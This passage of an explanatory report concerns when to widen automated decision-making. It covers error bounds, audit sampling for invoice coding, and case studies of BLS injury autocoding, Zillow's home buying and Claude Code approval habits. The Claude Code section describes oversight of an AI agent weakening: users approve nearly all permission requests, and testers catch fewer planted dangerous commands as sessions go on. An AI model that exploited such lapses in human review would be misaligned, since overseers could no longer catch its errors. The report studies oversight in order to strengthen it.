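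The coin tosses never stop, because the rule that always abstains can't be shown to be wrong. It stays on the list and disagrees with any rule that would act. By contrast, the KWIK learner of the strict view stops abstaining on a kind of case once it is certain of the answer.

Gangrade and colleagues compare their learner with the best rule on the list, meaning the one that makes no mistakes and abstains least often. Over T cases, with p below one half and with probability at least 1 − δ, they prove that

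mistakes ≤ 9N × ln(2N/δ) / p

extra abstentions ≤ pT + √(2p(1 − p)T × ln(2/δ)) + 2 × ln(2/δ).

The learner checks each answer with probability p, so it catches a faulty rule after about 1/p errors on average. Over T cases, this adds about pT reviews. With 10,000 cases, checking 1% adds about 100 reviews and lets a faulty rule make about 100 errors before the learner discards it. Checking 10% adds about 1,000 reviews and reduces the errors to about 10.

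The exact limits are less useful for a small customer. With the 15 thresholds, a 5% checking rate and δ at 10%, the second limit allows about 350 extra reviews in a year of 6,000 invoices, which is reasonable. The first limit allows more than 16,000 mistakes, though the customer sends only 15,000 invoices in two and a half years. It is this high because it applies even when an adversary chooses each case after seeing how the learner has behaved. Ordinary invoices should cause far fewer errors.

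Gangrade and colleagues prove that every learner faces this trade-off. As long as extra abstentions remain a small share of all cases, worst-case mistakes multiplied by extra abstentions must grow at least in proportion to T, the number of cases. Suppose a bold rule codes a certain type of invoice and a cautious rule abstains on it. A learner that rarely reviews such invoices can't tell whether the bold rule is always right or occasionally wrong, so it will sometimes automate when it shouldn't. By their formula, a learner that makes only 60 extra abstentions over 6,000 invoices when the bold rule is always right can be made to commit at least 18 mistakes, on average, when the rule is occasionally wrong. With 600 extra abstentions, the guaranteed minimum falls to between one and two mistakes.

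This is why some random review has to continue after certification. If p stays constant, the learner catches a failing rule after about the same number of errors whether the failures begin in the rule's first month or its third year. If the supplier stops the random reviews because the record has been clean, later errors on automated invoices will not appear in the record.

The invoice customer can't discard a threshold after one mistake, because its 2% budget permits some. Gangrade and colleagues had the same difficulty in their experiments on images and gas-sensor readings, where none of the 600 rules was free of errors. They discarded a rule only after it had made at least

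εn + √(2εn)

errors in n cases with feedback, where ε is the tolerated error rate. With ε at 2%, this means two errors in 30 audited invoices or four in 90. The relaxed learner made few more mistakes than the best rule on the list and abstained about as often or less. But the proofs don't cover this version.

### An audit sample for the invoice customer

At 60% coverage, the system codes 300 invoices a month without a person. Suppose reviewers audit 5% of these, or 15, and the error rate suddenly jumps from 2% to 6%. The chance that the sample contains at least one error that month is

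1 − 0.94¹⁵ ≈ 60%.

The audit has a 40% chance of finding no errors in a month when the system makes 18 instead of six. If the reviewers can see the model's codes and miss 60% of the wrong ones, their chance of finding at least one error falls to about 30%, so the audit should be blind.

One error doesn't prove that anything has changed either. The table compares larger audits and shows, for each, the number of errors that would lead the supplier to narrow automation.

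| Invoices audited each month | Errors that trigger action | Chance of acting if the rate is still 2% | Chance of acting if the rate is 6% | Time for blind review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 26% | 60% | 45 minutes |
| 30 | 2 | 12% | 54% | 1.5 hours |
| 60 | 3 | 12% | 71% | 3 hours |
| 100 | 4 | 14% | 86% | 5 hours |

Doubling the audit from 15 to 30 invoices a month mostly reduces false alarms. To detect the jump reliably within a month, the customer needs to audit about 100 invoices, a third of those it automates. That would take five of the 15 hours that automation saves each month compared with coding everything by hand. A customer whose errors do little harm may prefer a smaller audit and a longer wait. Auditing 15 invoices a month gives a 94% chance of seeing at least one error within three months of the jump, but by then the system will have made about 54 mistakes, compared with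 18 after one month.

The supplier should mix audited invoices into the ordinary queue of abstentions without marking them, so that reviewers have no reason to treat them as safe. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes similar forced reviews for security staff, and would also keep a record of every case the system handled alone for an auditor to inspect later. The proposal is untested, but such records would let the supplier check a whole category of past invoices after the audit finds a problem.

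An audit can find more errors in the same time if it concentrates on risky invoices. In the earlier example, the 300 automated invoices consist of 240 regular bills with one error among them and 60 equipment purchases with five. People would review 30 invoices whether the supplier audited 10% of each group or 5% of the bills and 30% of the equipment purchases.

| | Equal rates | Risk-weighted rates |
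|---|---|---|
| Regular bills audited | 24 | 12 |
| Equipment purchases audited | 6 | 18 |
| Errors found in an average month | 0.6 | 1.55 |
| Typical error in the estimated rate | 2.4 percentage points | 1.8 percentage points |
| Chance of seeing an error that month if the rate on regular bills jumps to 6% | 77% | 52% |

The supplier must correct for the uneven sampling. In a risk-weighted audit, the raw error rate would average about 5%, more than twice the true rate, because the sample contains so many equipment purchases. The correction divides the errors found in each group by the share of the group that people audited:

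estimated errors = (errors in regular bills / 0.05) + (errors in equipment purchases / 0.30).

On average this gives 0.05 / 0.05 + 1.5 / 0.30 = 6 errors, which is the correct 2% of 300. A single month's estimate can be far off because one wrong regular bill counts as 20 errors and adds 6.7 percentage points. The supplier should therefore average the results over several months.

The main drawback of risk weighting, shown in the last row of the table, is that it takes reviews away from cases the supplier believes are safe, so the supplier is slower to notice when they no longer are. If the audit rate for a group falls to zero, no reweighting can recover its error rate.

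*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) supports keeping some ordinary review of cases that look safe. It simulates checks on payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it when they combined this with ordinary review. Ordinary review still helped when the AI flagged every error it could detect, raising the number from 21 to 27, because there were some types of error the AI could not detect.

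The invoice supplier could therefore set a minimum audit rate of 5% for every group and use any remaining review time on the riskier groups. It should choose the rates before the month begins and record the rate for each invoice, because the correction depends on these rates. It should also exclude the 200 invoices on which the system abstained, because selective risk does not include their errors.

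## What happened when automated scope was widened

Three real cases provide first-hand figures on what happens when organisations widen automation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) spent years expanding the automatic coding of injury reports. The property company Zillow rapidly expanded a home-buying programme that depended on price forecasts, then closed it after heavy losses. The AI company Anthropic measured how often users of its coding agent let it act without approval. All three systems use learned models within rules set by people. None is a per-customer model, so the cases offer lessons about removing review but not about how fast a model learns one customer's habits.

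### Injury reports: a slow expansion with two retreats

In the mid-2010s, the annual BLS survey collected about 300,000 short accounts of workplace injuries each year. Each account needs six codes, for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, and the main and secondary sources of harm. The work resembles invoice coding, except that every employer's cases use the same codes and BLS already had many coded cases to train on.

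People assigned every code until 2014. According to *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024), BLS first used the model only for review and then gradually expanded its use. The model assigned a code itself when its confidence exceeded a threshold. The shares below come from the BLS table *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, and the averages are simple means across the six codes.

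| Survey year | Occupation | Event | Average of six codes | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 4% | First automatic codes, for occupation only |
| 2015 | 60% | 0% | 27% | Nature of injury and part of body added |
| 2016 | 75% | 14% | 42% | Event and main source added |
| 2017 | 77% | 46% | 51% | – |
| 2018 | 86% | 59% | 68% | Neural network introduced |
| 2019 | 90% | 73% | 85% | Secondary source added |
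| 2020 | 65% | 66% | 66% | People coded all cases mentioning COVID |
| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 92% | COVID cases automated, newer type of network |
| 2022 | 83% | 93% | 92% | – |
| 2023 | 89% | 81% | 81% | New classification of injuries |

The early figures overstate how much work the system did alone. BLS economist Alexander Measure notes in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (2017) that BLS coders reviewed the automatic codes in the data he used, which ran to 2015. This puts the system at the stage of the staged schemes where it acts after approval.

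The evidence for widening came from a blind test. BLS took 1,000 cases from 2011, when it did not yet code any automatically, and gave each to three experts in different regions. The experts couldn't see the original codes or discuss the cases, and specialists in the national office settled their disagreements. Measure then compared the final codes with the models' codes and with the codes that BLS's manual process had produced in 2011. That process included automatic consistency checks and both state and national review.

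| Code | Manual process correct | Logistic regression correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68% | 75% | 79% |
| Nature of injury | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Part of body | 84% | 88% | 92% |
| Event | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Main source | 63% | 67% | 76% |

Logistic regression, a simpler model, did the automatic coding until 2017. It beat the manual process on all five codes. The neural network made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the manual process.

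These results suggest that passing a case to a person is not always the safe choice. The invoice customer treats a person's code as correct, but people at BLS had chosen the wrong event code in almost half of the cases. Many cases were ambiguous. A job title such as "firefighter/paramedic" fits two occupation codes, and pairs of the regional experts agreed only 70.4% of the time on average.

BLS therefore had a reason to choose its threshold differently from a customer with an error budget. In his slides, *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure describes trying every threshold from 0% to 100% to find the one that gave the highest overall quality. At each threshold, he combined the model's codes above it with people's codes below it and compared the mixture with the experts' answers.

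This method can justify a high selective risk. The neural network in the 2017 test was wrong on 30% of event codes when it coded every case. Even if a model with that error rate abstained only on errors, more than a quarter of its automatic codes would still be wrong at 95% coverage. BLS has since adopted a newer type of network, which may be more accurate. Automation could still improve BLS's statistics at error rates that would be unacceptable in the invoice customer's ledger, because the manual process was wrong even more often. Many of the wrong codes were also close to the correct ones. When Measure compared only the first two digits of the event codes, the network was right 87% of the time and the manual process 82%.

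The test was less informative about later years. Its cases were from 2011, which fell within the period covered by the network's training data, 2011 to 2015. BLS's yearly table shows how coverage grew but doesn't include error rates, so it can't show whether accuracy held up.

Before two large changes, Measure had advised handling unexpected changes by moving slowly, keeping people involved, and holding back a sample of cases for continual reassessment.

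In 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had people code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", and the average share of automatic codes fell from 85% to 66%. This fixed rule, placed in front of a learned model, was broad. People coded even the occupation in those cases, although a nurse's job title is no harder to code when the nurse has caught COVID. The extra work produced training data. BLS added COVID cases to the model's training and reports that it automated about 92% of all codes in 2021 and 2022. The higher figure isn't purely a recovery, because BLS also changed the type of network in 2021 and began collecting details of cases in which workers changed duties but missed no days.

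The second change was a new injury classification in 2023, which resembles a new chart of accounts. Measure had warned in 2017 that BLS might need to return to manual coding until it had enough cases under the new system. BLS instead converted its training data to the new classification, and the average automatic share of the five injury codes fell only from 94% to 80%. The automatic share of occupation codes, which belong to a separate classification, rose from 83% to 89%. The timing suggests that BLS could reduce automation where the rules had changed without reducing it elsewhere, although the table doesn't give reasons for the changes in share.

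BLS knew about both changes without waiting for an audit. An unannounced change, such as employers starting to describe injuries in a new way, would have been a harder test of its monitoring. The episodes show that people can use their knowledge of outside events to limit automation, but they give little evidence of how soon BLS would detect a hidden decline in accuracy.

### Zillow: buying faster than results arrived

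In 2018, Zillow began buying homes directly from owners to renovate and resell. Its algorithms had to estimate what a home was worth and how its value would change before resale, so Zillow learned whether an estimate was right only after it had bought the home and found a buyer.

Most of what is publicly known about how Zillow removed review comes from shareholders' allegations, as summarised in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), a US district court order. The court allowed most of the case to proceed, but at that stage it had to accept the factual claims as true, so it made no finding on whether they were.

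According to the complaint, Zillow originally had a pricing expert adjust the Zestimate, its model's estimate of a home's value, before making a first offer. In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as the initial offer in some markets, without the expert's adjustment. In its press release, Zillow presented this as a sign of confidence in the model.

Zillow's profit per home in the second quarter may have looked encouraging, but it was far outside the company's target range. The chief operating officer told analysts that the company wanted its profit or loss per home to stay within two percentage points of zero. The actual margin was 5.76 points, which he attributed partly to rising house prices. Good results that come from a rising market are weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate, and they give no protection if the market slows.

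The complaint alleges that Zillow was also missing its targets for buying homes and responded with "Project Ketchup", which added fixed increases to its offers and pushed them well above the prices that both the algorithm and the pricing analysts had indicated. Between about June and August, offers allegedly rose by an average of 4% to 8%. If this is correct, managers overruled both the algorithm and the analysts who checked it in order to buy more homes, so the failure wasn't simply due to an unsupervised algorithm.

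In the third quarter, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. Revenue from the programme was more than six times its level a year earlier. On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the programme and wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. The write-down equals about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, or roughly 8% of the average price of the homes sold, compared with a target range of plus or minus two percentage points. This comparison is rough because a write-down isn't the same as a final profit margin.

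Chief executive Rich Barton said that house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected. The shareholders instead stress the deliberate increases in offers. Both explanations may be partly right, and the published losses don't show how much each contributed.

Three features of home buying made fast growth especially dangerous. The first is delay. Zillow bought more than three homes for each one it sold, so its purchases ran far ahead of the results that could have shown whether its prices were right. At about 3,200 purchases a month, each month without a warning exposed thousands more homes to the same mistake. Renovation made the delay worse, and faster offers were of little use when later stages couldn't keep up. Zillow confirmed that limited renovation and resale capacity had pushed some sales into the next quarter, and the complaint says that contractors had begun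 refusing jobs.

Homes also share a market, so thousands of purchases, like phone bills from one vendor, can provide much less evidence than their number suggests. If forecasts are typically off by 5% for reasons specific to each home, the errors mostly cancel across 9,680 homes, and the average is off by about 0.05%. But if a change in the whole market causes the 5% error, the average is still off by 5%.

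Finally, owners choose whether to accept an offer, and they are more likely to refuse one below the home's value than one above it. Even if the model's estimates were right on average across all offers, Zillow could overpay for the homes it ended up buying. The error rate that matters is the one on accepted offers, which a test on every home in a city would not measure.

Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter even though it was closing the programme, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. It planned to wind down the business over several quarters and cut about a quarter of its staff. Zillow had to complete purchases and find buyers, whereas a supplier of invoice software can stop automatic coding on the day it finds a problem, then search the ledger for wrong codes.

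### Users who stop approving each action

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. When Anthropic collected its first set of figures, users had to approve each action by default but could switch to full automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions.

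This is closer to a per-customer expansion than the other two cases because each user decides from personal experience, but the model is not fitted to each user. A supplier could learn from the figures how people widen automated scope when nobody requires them to pass a test first, but little about when a per-user model becomes safe.

Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action before it happens to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they supervised it the same way.

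Some evidence suggests that greater trust was justified. Among Anthropic staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But these users worked for the agent's maker, and Claude, which also powers the agent, classified the tasks and judged whether they had succeeded.

Other patterns fit habit or preference at least as well. The longest turns grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes in about three months, with no sharp jumps when Anthropic released new models. Jumps would be more likely if users had mainly been responding to measured improvements in the model. Some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start but needed time to find the setting. Others may have left after bad experiences before reaching 750 sessions, which would make the remaining group look more trusting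 even if no individual had changed.

Personal experience is still evidence, and the clean-run formula can be used to estimate its strength. After 50 independent sessions without a serious mistake, a user can be 95% confident that the rate of such mistakes is below about 6% per session. After 750, the limit is about 0.4%. Long-standing users may therefore have reasonable grounds for granting more freedom, provided that they would have noticed mistakes and the new tasks resemble the old ones. The new users who already approved everything automatically had much less evidence.

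Later figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) make habit look more important. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval worked badly.

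A perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe and useful, so a 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Interpreting the rate requires an independent measure of errors. The invoice model suggests a wrong code for 15% of invoices, so reviewers who approved 97% of its suggestions would catch at most a fifth of its errors. Nobody has a comparable error rate for all the requests that Claude Code users saw.

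Anthropic's experiment with planted errors provides stronger evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The commands never ran, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Even so, it is hard to explain the decline by growing evidence of safety, since none of the earlier requests showed that a clearly dangerous command had become safe.

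If ordinary users missed errors at the same rate, their approval history would be almost useless as a test. A run of 149 approvals without a refusal would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 15%, rather than below 2%. Users get better information from what happens afterwards, for example when a program fails to run.

Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan gives the user a meaningful choice about the work, whereas a request to run one more command often interrupts it. The difference suggests that people may review decisions better when there are fewer, larger ones, although a user may reject a plan because of taste and not because it contains an error.

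The figures support a mixed explanation in which users probably learn something about what the agent can do, and many also stop reading its requests because these are frequent and usually harmless. The published data don't show users measuring an error rate before they widen the agent's scope.

### What separated the three cases

| | BLS injury coding | Zillow's home buying | Claude Code users |
|---|---|---|---|
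| Evidence before widening | Blind comparison with experts on 1,000 cases | Confidence in the pricing model and profits helped by rising prices | Mostly personal experience |
| Remaining review | People coded cases below the threshold and, in the early years, reviewed automatic codes | Pricing analysts, whom managers allegedly overruled | Interruptions, plus approval in sessions that still required it |
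| Speed of detection | BLS responded to known changes in the same survey year, but the speed for hidden errors is unknown | About five months from the alleged price increases to closure | Fast if the software visibly fails, unknown otherwise |
| Ability to reverse | Coders can reread the description and change the code | Zillow could resell only at the market price | Often good, since users can test code before release |

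BLS had by far the best evidence before it widened automation, but that evidence could not cover a new disease or a classification that did not yet exist. Being able to return particular cases to people was therefore as important as the original test. Zillow had less room to recover because it committed money to each home before it knew the result. An equally inaccurate model would have done much less damage if it had only suggested prices, or if Zillow had limited its purchases until more homes had sold.

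Claude Code users can approve less beforehand and still find many mistakes afterwards because software, as Anthropic acknowledges, is unusually easy to test and compare before release. Mistakes in automatic account codes are harder to notice. A fuel receipt in the wrong account causes no crash, and the ledger still balances. If an invoice software supplier removed approvals as experienced programmers do, it would not have similar tests to catch the mistakes.

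The effect of pace remains uncertain because nobody expanded the same system at two speeds, and the cases differed in other ways. BLS was producing statistics, Zillow was spending its own capital under pressure to meet a growth target, and Claude Code users were choosing settings for their own work. Zillow might still have misjudged the market if it had expanded more slowly, though it would have owned fewer homes when it did. BLS might have been able to automate years earlier without losing accuracy, since its models already beat the manual process in testing.

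The published cases are also a biased sample. Zillow's failure is well documented because a listed company had to report its losses and shareholders sued. BLS publishes its methods as part of its work, and Anthropic benefits from explaining how people use its product. A firm whose software puts 6% of its invoices in the wrong accounts may never discover the problem, let alone publish it. A firm that reviews every invoice for three years when it could safely have automated half of them also has no visible failure to report. Counting published failures would therefore give a poor estimate of how often firms widen automation too soon, and an even poorer one of how often they widen it too late.
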